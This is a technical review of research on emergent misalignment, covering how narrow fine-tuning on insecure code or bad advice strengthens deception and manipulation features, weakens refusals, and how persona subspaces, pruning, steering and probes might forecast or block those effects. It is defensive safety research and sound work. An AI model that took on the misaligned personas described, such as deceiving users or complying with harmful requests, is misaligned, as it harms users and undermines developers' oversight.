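*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results for four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. Steering could also return misaligned models almost to their original misalignment rates.

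A feature that reverses an off-target effect may have played little part in producing it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features that fine-tuning had weakened most. Strengthening any one of several of these features made a misaligned model behave well again, but many of the most effective ones caused only limited misalignment when weakened in the original model.

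### Removing a direction during training

Nadaf's most striking result is the fall from 27.7% to 0.0%. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, every pass through the model removed the subspace from the activations at the same three layers:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the subspace's directions. The projection also blocks the error signal from flowing back through those directions. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing and found no misaligned answers among 2,100. The rate of misaligned answers also fell to 0.0% with extreme-sports data, and was 0.02% after a second pass through the financial data.

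But the model also lost the behaviour it was supposed to learn. The share of its financial answers that followed the bad advice fell from 90% to 0%. Nadaf had decided in advance that the drop should be no more than five percentage points. The result is hard to interpret because a financial answer counts as following the training data if its alignment score is below 50, so anything that makes all the model's answers more aligned will appear to erase the narrow behaviour. A separate test of the bad advice would have shown whether the model had learned anything from it.

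Another possible explanation is that the model may have learned to give bad advice only while the subspace was missing. When Nadaf switched off the projection, the original activations along the subspace returned and presumably made the model more cautious. Testing the model with the projection still on would be an easy way to check this, but none of the reported experiments does so.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because four random directions out of 5,120 carry about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona subspace carries much more. Removing any subspace that the model uses heavily might have interfered with the training. Nadaf acknowledges this but did not test a control subspace that carried the same share of the activations. Nadaf repeated the training three times but used only one random subspace.

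Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, provides better evidence that removal can limit the spread of a narrow behaviour without preventing the behaviour itself. Its developers first fine-tuned a model on insecure code and looked for directions, either principal components or sparse features, that distinguished it from the original. They read the texts that activated each direction most, and some of these concerned crime, violence or secrets. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the suspicious directions removed from its activations.

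Removing the chosen principal components reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples instead were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding, so less training does not explain the improvement. Removing random directions also reduced misalignment less than removing the chosen ones.

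This experiment is the closest of these to an intervention on a signature, because the directions come from comparing the edited model with the original. It also involves a kind of forecast, because a person reads the directions and decides which would cause trouble without seeing any misaligned answers. But the developers already knew that insecure code could cause emergent misalignment, and this must have made the suspicious directions easier to recognize. The method also failed on some simpler tasks. In one, a model had to separate a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, and the developers couldn't find directions that isolated the two.

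Removal can even backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-weight model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning, and its misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering. For example, if the training data favour a value of 1 along the direction and the steering subtracts 3, the weights learn to add 4. Once the steering stops, the value is 3 too high. Projecting out the direction doesn't encourage this compensation, because it removes whatever the weights add along it.

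### Removing weights before training

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed individual weights instead of activation directions. They gave each weight W a score,

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on bad advice from an already fine-tuned model. To first order, setting W to zero changes the loss by −I(W). If W is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. The weight was helping to produce the bad advice. Orgad and colleagues set the highest-ranking weights of this kind to zero, but spared any that mattered for ordinary tasks. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice.

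In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, pruning reduced misalignment outside the training domain but left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. A judge scored the narrow behaviour separately from alignment, which avoids the problem with Nadaf's measurement. Nadaf used one of the same Qwen models, so preventing misalignment in that model doesn't have to mean losing the narrow behaviour.

Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect, and removing the weights that help the model comply with harmful requests had it only occasionally. This fits other evidence that emergent misalignment and weakened refusals are different problems. Pruning also had drawbacks, including a significant drop in coding performance when Orgad and colleagues pruned the 14-billion-weight Qwen model using extreme-sports data.

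The misalignment rate may also overstate the improvement. After training on risky financial advice, one Qwen model responded to "Hey I feel bored" by suggesting illegal street racing, which received an alignment score of 1. The pruned version advised the user to "think big" and daydream about radical changes, which scored 64. Only scores below 30 count as misaligned, but the financial training still seems to have affected this answer.

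### Testing whether a finished edit uses a direction

A more direct test of whether an edit uses a direction is to remove that direction from the finished model as it answers. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace this way, misalignment fell by about 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. The fine-tuned model evidently uses the persona subspace for some of its misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or the test may have been too weak, because it removed the subspace at only three layers and the layers in between could write it back.

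*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that activations in a Qwen model with 235 billion weights occupied fewer effective directions after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code. The edit may therefore have narrowed the range of characters the model can represent, as well as moving the model towards a darker character. Subtracting a "dark character" direction wouldn't restore that range.

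Ranking features by how much they changed can also pick out irrelevant ones, since drift changes features too. OpenAI tried a different ranking on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The researchers sampled 35 pairs of answers from the model, one aligned and one misaligned for the same prompt. They estimated how much each feature contributed to each answer, ranked the features by the difference, and tested the top ones by steering. Both answers come from the same fine-tuned model, so drift can't account for the difference between them. But a feature could score highly even if fine-tuning hadn't changed it. Good evidence that the edit worked through a feature would show that the edit changed the feature and that this change contributed to the misaligned answers.

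*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* applies a similar test to attention heads. For each of its three fine-tuned models, it copies one head's output at a time into the original model and measures how far the activations move towards a misalignment direction. It then replaces the outputs of the five strongest heads in the fine-tuned model with those from the original. The table gives the misalignment rates for nine prompts with 16 answers each.

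| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads clearly matter, especially in the finance and sports models, but it is less clear what their changes consist of. A head's output depends on its input, so fine-tuning can change the output by altering earlier layers, even if the head's own weights stay the same.

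Three of the top five heads recur in every model, which is almost certainly not due to chance with 368 candidates. But these heads might be prominent after any fine-tuning, and the study did not check this by repeating the search on a harmlessly fine-tuned model.

To test whether the three heads had the same function in each model, the researchers transferred the heads' outputs between models and measured the effect on the preference for misaligned answers. In the finance model, outputs from the medical model had 59% of the effect of the finance model's own heads. In the medical model, outputs from the sports model had 119% of the effect of the medical model's own heads. Results for single prompts varied much more, from 2% to 273%. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, but a shared location doesn't imply an identical function. All the fixed answers in this test came from the medical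 model, which may have influenced the comparison.

### The same direction in the weights

Nadaf's projection had no effect on misalignment when applied to the weight gradient instead of the activations. The gradient projection stops the fine-tuned matrices from writing directly along the subspace, but they can still write along another direction, which a later layer may turn into the persona direction. The activation projection removes the persona component wherever it came from. The gradient result therefore doesn't show that the subspace matters in activations but not in weights.

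The training setups also differed. LoRA changed seven types of matrix in the activation experiment, but only the two that write to the residual stream in the gradient experiment. Each result is valid against its own control, but comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of moving the projection from activations to weights.

Nadaf also tried the opposite restriction, allowing the two types of matrix to change only along the subspace. Misalignment still reached 11.5%, and about half of the narrow behaviour remained. This is a substantial effect, given that the matrices could write to at most 12 directions. Without a run restricted to 12 random directions, we can't tell how much of the effect is due to the persona subspace in particular.

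Only 0.3% of the total size of the finished weight differences lay along the subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the columns of the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added the persona direction to the activations again. The model began to favour misaligned answers at the same strength as before. A new extraction recovered a subspace about 97% inside the one Nadaf had removed.

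A forecaster who searched ΔW for the persona direction would find almost nothing and might conclude that the edit was safe. Activation differences are a better signature for detecting the change, because they include what later layers do with the output of the new weights. To explain how the edit works, the forecaster would still need to connect those differences to ΔW.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, offer a possible way to do this. They split a weight matrix into rank-one components, as singular value decomposition does, but tie each component to one sparse activation feature, so that it operates only when that feature is active:

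Wx ≈ Σ g_c(v_c · x)u_c

The gate g_c is 1 when feature *c* is active and 0 otherwise. Cao and colleagues removed the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen target feature and ran the edited model on a million tokens. They divided the change in the target feature by the change in other features, then compared this ratio with the ratio from removing the same number of random components.

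In one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, the edits were 6.7 times as concentrated on the target as random ones, and 11.1 times when there could be several targets. An older decomposition method, with components chosen in the same way, did no better than random, so choosing components with a large estimated effect doesn't fully explain the gain. The edits still had large side effects. For a single target, the change in the target feature was only about 5% of the change in other features.

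Cao and colleagues measured features, not the model's answers, and left fine-tuning differences to future work. If the method works on ΔW, it could show which new components write to a persona feature indirectly, through later layers. That would be more useful than checking whether ΔW points along the persona direction.

### From a causal direction to a forecast

Nadaf also reports a forecast that someone could make before fine-tuning. For each question, it uses one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length, sampled from models that were already misaligned. The margin is

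M = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

Nadaf then calculates the direction of the first training step. The Adam optimizer's first step changes nearly every weight by the same amount, so only the sign of each gradient matters, and the direction is u = −sign(∇L). The forecast for a question is

R = ∇M · u

This is the earlier gradient account, but it includes Adam's first step. A positive R means the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

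To test the forecasts, Nadaf fine-tuned the model three times on insecure code and three times on the educational version, and measured the margins at six points between steps 20 and 375. Across 75 groups of questions, the correlation between forecast and actual change was 0.77 to 0.80. The correlation was as strong at step 20 as at the end of training.

That is a good result for a calculation made before training, but most of it does not depend on the particular edit. Nadaf found that the forecast for one dataset predicted the changes under the other nearly as well. The forecast mainly identifies questions whose margins move easily, as the baseline for general sensitivity would. The forecasts for insecure code were higher in 69% of the groups, but only by about 7% on average.

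The score also ranked some datasets wrongly, which would have misled a developer who used it as a warning. Ordinary, harmless chat had a higher average score than insecure code (cosine similarity of 0.024 against 0.019). Insecure code with its answers shuffled among the prompts scored higher still (0.032).

The small difference between insecure and educational code also did not appear in the model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. This is the reverse of the forecast and of Betley and colleagues' original result.

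The margin may be a poor guide to behaviour. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on harmful data raised the log-probability of the fixed misaligned answers by 128 on average, and training on harmless data raised it by 115. Yet 26.9% of the answers the harmfully trained model generated on its own were misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the harmlessly trained model. A long answer can become much more probable and still be so unlikely that the model never gives it.

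More fundamentally, this forecast is calculated from the gradients of the margin and the training loss, without the persona subspace. Nadaf describes the result as evidence that fine-tuning uses the subspace from the first step, but the correlation would be the same if nobody had extracted the subspace, so it doesn't show that the subspace would have forecast anything.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* gives a reason to doubt that a causal direction is enough for a forecast. The researchers searched a million web documents for text associated with the features that controlled misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from them did. A forecast based only on how strongly the text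 activates those features could therefore have raised many false alarms. Trait projections of training data may do better because they compare each response with the model's own, but they would need testing on data like this.

A shared direction also does not easily explain differences between edits. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* recounts that in 2025 Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and could suppress misalignment across models. Nadaf compared three published models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Their activation shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters, though harmless fine-tunes would have been a stricter comparison. But training on financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51, while training on medical advice raised it on financial questions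 by only 11. If both edits move the model in nearly the same direction, something else must explain a gap this large, such as how far each edit moves the model or how sensitive each set of questions is.

The effect of combining datasets is no easier to forecast. Nadaf compared training on a fixed amount of harmful data spread over four fields with adding together four separately trained adapters. The combined training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding the adapters did, but its full margin was 9.2 lower. Its misalignment rate was 26.9%, against an average of 15.4% for training on one field, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Nadaf concludes that spreading harmful data over more topics increases misalignment. Given the mixed results, that is a reasonable hypothesis at most, especially since they come from one researcher and one 14-billion-weight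 model.

Pruning comes closer to forecasting the effects of a new edit. Orgad and colleagues identified weights using one type of bad advice, and removing those weights often reduced the misalignment caused by another type. They had therefore found some of the weights that the second edit would depend on before making it. A developer could use this to decide where to intervene, but not to predict which questions the edited model will answer badly or whether an unfamiliar dataset will cause misalignment.

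Nadaf's subspace would allow a more direct test, because it is already fixed. A researcher could train briefly on several dozen new datasets, including harmless ones, and measure how far each run moves the activations along the subspace on neutral prompts. If those distances were better than the size of the activation change alone at predicting which fully trained models became misaligned, the direction would have forecast the effect. The datasets should include insecure and educational code, preferably in a larger model where the two lead to clearly different behaviour.

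## Forecasting whole tables of effects against simple baselines

Testing a forecast on one edit can't show whether the signature predicts anything specific to that edit, because the forecast may only describe what most edits do. Researchers can check this with a table of effects that has a row for each intervention and a column for each behaviour. Hunter and colleagues measured large tables of this kind for changes to models' weights, but did not forecast the effects from a measured signature. Ong and colleagues also measured large tables and forecast effects from activations, but they steered the models instead of changing their weights.

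### Twenty-four traits in three models

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy, caring about animals and claiming to be sentient. They tried to strengthen each one in Qwen3.5-9B, in its base version (which has had no chat training), and in Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a much larger model from Nvidia.

They used four methods to give a model a trait, though not every model got all four. They described the trait in a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) or put eight example answers in the prompt. They also fine-tuned a rank-32 LoRA adapter on 50 example answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward answers in which a judge model found the trait. Only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights.

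After each run, they scored the model on all 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions per trait. They left out 24 of the 240 runs because these barely changed the trait they were meant to strengthen. In the remaining runs, off-target effects were typically about a quarter as large as the on-target effect. The table gives the rank correlation of each of several forecasts with the off-target effects of fine-tuning.

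| Forecast | What the forecaster needs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the same fine-tuning on the other two models | The same edit made twice elsewhere | 0.71 |
| Effects of a system prompt for the trait | The original model | 0.58 |
| Drift | Results for the other traits on the same model | 0.58 |
| Effects of reinforcement learning for the trait | A different weight edit to the same model | 0.42 |
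| Claude Opus 5.5 | Trait definitions and test questions | Up to 0.35 |
| Training on "nothing in particular" | Three untargeted edits to the same model | 0.34 |
| The model's forecast about itself | The original model | 0.24 |

Results from other models are the best guide, but those models were trained on the same 50 answers, so any other trait visible in the answers could affect all three models alike. For instance, if the answers written to show narcissism are also curt, every model may learn to be curt. Hunter and colleagues had a judge score every example answer on all the other traits so that they could replace questions that mixed traits, but they did not use these scores as a forecast. Doing so would have provided a valuable baseline, because it needs only the training data.

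The system prompt is the most practical of the strong forecasts. A developer who plans to train a model to be more cooperative can first tell it to be cooperative and see what else changes. This takes very little work, so a signature that predicted no better would hardly be worth computing. We don't know how much a system prompt would improve a forecast that already uses drift, because Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast separately.

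Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, could read the definitions, the test questions and the judge's instructions, but none of the results. It made forecasts under ten conditions, and in most of them it was instructed to assume a particular theory of how traits spread. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and it did about as well with no theory as with the best one.

In one condition, "representation geometry", Claude was told to assume that traits are directions in activation space and that training on one trait affects another in proportion to how well their directions align. Claude had no activations to measure, so its forecasts relied on guesses about the geometry. Hunter and colleagues did not test forecasts made from a measured signature, so the modest scores are not evidence against using one.

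Another condition had Claude assume that traits go together in models as they do in people, and reached 0.32. It failed badly on cooperation, which tends to go with caring in people. Training on cooperation made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on the standardized scale. Predicting exceptions like this correctly would take more than common sense.

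### Drift and training on "nothing in particular"

The drift forecast for one trait is the average effect of training for the other traits. It uses no information about the trait itself, yet it does as well as a system prompt that describes the trait.

For example, suppose training for trait A moves three behaviours by +0.9, +0.1 and −0.8, and training for trait B moves them by +0.5, +0.2 and −0.9. Using B's row to forecast A's gives a perfect rank correlation, because the behaviours are in the same order in both rows. But B's row would score just as well for any other trait that produced this order, so the perfect score is not evidence that the forecast captures anything specific to A.

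| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for trait A | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Training for trait B | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| A minus B | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The last row shows how A differs from B, and its order is different. A useful signature should predict that training for A raises the first behaviour more than training for B does, and lowers the third slightly less. Hunter and colleagues scored their forecasts on the raw effects, so the 0.71 correlation for other models includes any drift that the models share. They don't report the correlation without that drift.

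To measure drift more directly, they built datasets in the same way as the trait datasets but without trying to bring out any trait, and trained three copies of each model on them. The resulting changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the drift from the trait runs but were much smaller. The table shows three of the largest cases for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Behaviour | Average change across trait runs | Change after training on nothing in particular |
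|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Much of what the average captures is therefore not a general effect of training. The choice of traits may explain part of the gap. Narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy, claims of superintelligence and several related traits tended to rise and fall together across the runs. An average over a set with many such traits will probably tilt towards self-importance, and a different set of 24 traits could produce a different average. The forecast that scored 0.58 is still a fair baseline, but not all of what it captures is drift.

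In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers written by three other models. Although the answers targeted no particular trait, Llama's traits moved towards those of two of the writers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini. For the third, a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. A developer could therefore forecast some of the drift by testing the model that wrote the training data.

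Drift may also partly undo earlier training. On Qwen3.5-9B, the traits that drifted upwards were mostly those on which the base version scores higher, and the correlation between the drift and the gap in scores was 0.88. Both are calculated by subtracting Qwen3.5-9B's starting score, which can create a correlation by itself, but the correlation was still 0.72 after controlling for that score. Comparing a chat model with its base version requires no new training, so the gap is another simple baseline for judging a signature's forecasts.

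Some alarming results look less specific to the trained trait once we allow for drift. Training on cooperation raises harmful compliance by an average of 0.84 across three models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average trait run already raises compliance by 0.56, so cooperation may account for only part of the effect.

### The directions of fine-tuning in activation space

An appendix by Hunter and colleagues contains measured activation differences from an earlier model and set of traits. For each of 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, they averaged the activation difference at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. This gives one direction per edit and 276 pairs.

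All 276 cosines were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because every edit moved the activations in the same direction along a shared axis. This axis carried about half (52%) of each direction's length, so two otherwise unrelated directions would have a cosine of 0.52 × 0.52, or 0.27. For the total to be negative, the rest of the two directions would need a cosine below about −0.37. This helps explain why even traits that are opposites in behaviour have positive cosines.

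Removing the shared axis produced the more serious result. Hunter and colleagues had identified traits that tended to change in opposite ways, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. Without the axis, the directions for these traits should have pointed away from each other, but they were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). Only one of six groups of related traits in the behavioural results, the group concerned with empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

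Neutral prompts may be part of the cause. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to play a game with a secret word moved their activations three to five times as far on prompts from the training domain as on neutral prompts. If trait training has the same effect, activations on 50 neutral prompts would mostly reflect the shared axis and little of what distinguishes one trait from another.

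The comparison also makes the strong assumption that two edits with opposite effects must move activations in opposite ways, but the model might detect a trait along one direction and respond to training along another. Ong and colleagues built their forecasts around the difference between those two directions.

### Why a symmetric score has to fail

Ong and colleagues added directions to the activations of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured 67 behaviours, ranging from empathy to the tendency to add security checks to code. They made each direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Between 47 and 52 of the directions, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. For each direction, they sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five steering strengths, and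 a judge model scored every answer on every behaviour. Each table of effects required about 128,000 answers.

Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects on other behaviours were statistically significant, and a typical significant one moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. In a small control experiment, random directions moved it by about 0.007. A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variance in each table.

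The usual heuristic is that steering towards one behaviour will affect another if their directions are similar. Similarity is symmetric, so a forecast based only on it must be the same for M(A → B), the effect on behaviour B of steering towards A, and for M(B → A). It therefore has the wrong sign for at least one effect in each of the opposite-signed pairs mentioned earlier, which make up 18–26% of the pairs with two significant effects. The argument applies to every symmetric score, including CLaRE's cosine score for fact edits. Multiplying the similarity by the target's sensitivity would allow the two forecasts to differ in size, but not in sign.

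But a symmetric score could still do well. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, the score could get both signs right in every other pair and one sign right in each of these, for a total of 87% of the effects. It could also get many sizes nearly right by forecasting the average of the two entries in each pair. Ong and colleagues estimate that 35–41% of the table's total squared size cannot be captured by any symmetric forecast. They don't rely on this figure, which is probably too low because it includes each behaviour's effect on itself.

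Cosine similarity falls far short of that limit, so asymmetry can't be the only reason it predicts poorly. On behaviours left out of the fit, it explained 6% of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. Similarity to the refusal direction, which developers might use as a safety check, did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals. A steering direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction could still weaken refusal.

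Fine-tuning effects are not very symmetric either. Hunter and colleagues used the effect of B on A to forecast the effect of A on B, with some adjustments for traits near the ends of the scale. The correlation was 0.56 for reinforcement learning but only 0.18 for fine-tuning.

This asymmetry is weak evidence against the first-order account of training, which implies that equally small steps have symmetric effects. Drift alone would make the effects asymmetric. If every edit raises trait A and lowers trait B, then training for A lowers B, while training for B raises A. The traits also have different scales, and training on 50 examples can move a model well beyond a small step. A proper test would compare losses after steps of equal size.

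### Following a direction through the model

The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues treats the behaviour being steered and the behaviour being affected differently. The steered behaviour has a direction *v*, which says what to add to the activations. The affected behaviour has a probe *r*, a direction fitted to predict the judge's score from activations a few layers later. Between the two layers, a linear map P estimates what the model does to an activation. The forecast is

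M̂(A → B) = (Pv_A) · r_B

Both the map and the probes come from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, with no steering.

Unlike a similarity score, this forecast can give A's effect on B and B's effect on A opposite signs. Suppose that, after the map, the steering directions are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, while the probes are (1, −0.4) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. The forecast is that steering towards A changes B by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5, and steering towards B changes A by (0, 1) · (1, −0.4) = −0.4. The cosine between the two steering directions is zero, so cosine similarity would miss both effects.

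To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out each steered behaviour in turn and compared the forecast row with the measured one. They kept only the 37 to 46 target behaviours for which the probes were reliable on ordinary text. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the written descriptions | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
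| Cosine between steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Target's average effect under other steering | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Direction followed through the model | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Row copied from the most similar direction | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

The method beats the target's average, which is the counterpart of the drift forecast, but loses this advantage on Gemma-3-4B when all 67 targets are included (0.221 against 0.257). It still captures something about the particular direction beyond the average, since it scored 0.187 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.256 on Qwen2.5-7B after Ong and colleagues subtracted each target's average effect. These scores are far below the 0.83 to 0.91 that a perfect forecast could reach given the noise in the measurements, so most of the pattern remains unexplained.

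The method's main claimed success is in predicting the signs of effects. For the 10% of effects it predicted would be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always choosing the more common sign. But cosine similarity, tested the same way, got 66–75%, and the differences were within the range of chance. The method has a clearer advantage over cosine similarity in ranking effects and in covering behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

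The absolute size of an effect depended more on which behaviour was measured than on which was steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5–15%. If a developer could test only five behaviours per direction, choosing those with the largest average effects would work better than using the forecast. Of the five choices, 42–54% would be among the largest effects, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. However, the developer would need to have already measured many other interventions to know these averages.

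A target's average predicts signed effects much less well in steering than in fine-tuning, where drift scored 0.58. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference probably comes from the design of the steering experiment. Ong and colleagues steered both towards and away from each behaviour and fitted a line through the results. A change that occurs whichever way they steer doesn't affect the slope of that line. Researchers could do something similar with weights by training one copy of a model for a trait and another against it, then subtracting one copy's row of effects from the other's.

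### From a steering direction to a weight difference

Steering adds the same vector at one layer for every input, whereas a weight edit adds ΔWx, which depends on the input x, usually in many layers. To use the method on a weight edit, a forecaster must first find a vector that can represent the edit.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, show how to calculate one. They imagine turning the edit up gradually, using weights W + sΔW, and ask how fast the activations begin to change as *s* rises from zero:

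d = average over inputs x of ∂h(x, s)/∂s at s = 0

They use *d* as a steering vector, but its dot product with a probe, d · r, could also serve as a forecast. Computing it requires only the original model and ΔW, without running the edited model.

Kunda and colleagues also show that the error from treating the change as a straight line is at most half the largest second derivative times s². This limit is small for a slight edit, but the finished edit has s = 1. They reduce the error by merging adapters in a way that keeps the second derivatives small, which doesn't help with somebody else's finished model. If the edited model exists, it is easier to run it on neutral prompts and measure the average activation difference directly, as Hunter and colleagues did. This removes the straight-line error.

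Averaging over inputs causes an error that direct measurement can't remove. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A layer outputs x + F(x), where F sets negative numbers to zero. For inputs of 1 and −1, the outputs are 2 and −1. If fine-tuning doubles F, the outputs become 3 and −1. The edit adds 1 for the first input and nothing for the second, so the best single estimate of its effect is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for each input.

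Adila and colleagues also work out where to take the measurement. Many current models have an MLP with three matrices:

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here φ is the nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small change to the matrices adds several terms to the output, including (ΔW_d)m. Shifting the MLP's input *h* produces counterparts to the other terms but not to this one, so a vector placed before the MLP would leave out part of the edit. Measuring just after the MLP includes this term but misses what attention has changed. In a Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the whole layer's output. The safest place to measure is after the layer has added everything to the residual stream.

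The probes also need new checks. Ong and colleagues steered a model without changing its later layers. Fine-tuning can change those layers, so a direction that represented empathy in the original model might affect the edited model's answers differently.

Even without that problem, the probes limited the forecast. Replacing the estimated activation change with the one measured during steering hardly improved the forecast on average, but fitting new probes to the measured effects of other steering directions raised the correlation for held-out directions to 0.65–0.70. Some of this gain may be leakage if the activation changes were measured on the test prompts. Still, it suggests that an activation difference contains much more information about side effects than a probe trained on ordinary text can extract. Fitting such probes for weight edits would require a collection of earlier edits with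 known effects.

With such a collection, an even simpler option is to find the earlier fine-tuning edit whose activation difference is closest to the new one's and copy its effects. The same approach worked best for steering in the table above, where the forecast copied the row of the most similar direction. It uses cosine similarity to compare one intervention with another, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply. The shared axis should be removed first, or all the edits will look alike. Hunter and colleagues had both the directions and the measured effects for their earlier set of traits, so they could try this without training another model.

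### A table of downloaded fine-tunes

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, come closer to testing signatures on real weight edits. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from a public website. Most of the developers presumably built them for ordinary purposes. They used 1,523 dangerous requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, to measure whether each adapter made the model safer or riskier.

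They then trained an additional adapter, DAIA, that makes an edited model report such changes. DAIA learned from measured changes in safety, including off-target ones, whereas diff interpretation tuning learned from fine-tunes with known purposes. At every layer that the fine-tuning adapter changes, DAIA receives the outputs of the original weights and of that adapter separately, so its input is very close to a signature. The edited model answers only a question about itself, such as how its safety on weapons has changed, so the forecast doesn't use its answers to the dangerous requests.

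The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the choices were "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier". The simple probe is a classifier trained on the edited model's activations.

| Test | Model | Always the commonest answer | Simple probe | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tunes, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 66.4 | 72.6 |
| New fine-tunes, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B | 53.7 | 50.9 | 60.6 |
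| New fine-tunes, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 48.4 | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| New fine-tunes, new categories | Gemma3-12B | 51.0 | 47.1 | 51.9 |

DAIA scores higher in every comparison, but by only 0.9 points in the hardest test on Gemma. On a metric that weights the three answers equally, it scored 26.3 in that test, compared with 22.5 for always giving the most common answer, so DAIA was probably giving that answer most of the time. The test set contained only about a tenth of the fine-tunes, roughly 20 across both models. The 13 categories add less evidence than their number suggests, because an edit that weakens refusals will tend to increase the risk in many of them at once.

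Predicting the most common answer for each category is an easy baseline, but Yoshida and colleagues don't report how well it does. They also don't report how well one could do by assuming that larger edits are riskier, or compare DAIA with someone who simply reads the description of the fine-tune. They have already measured the whole table, so the first two comparisons would take very little extra work.
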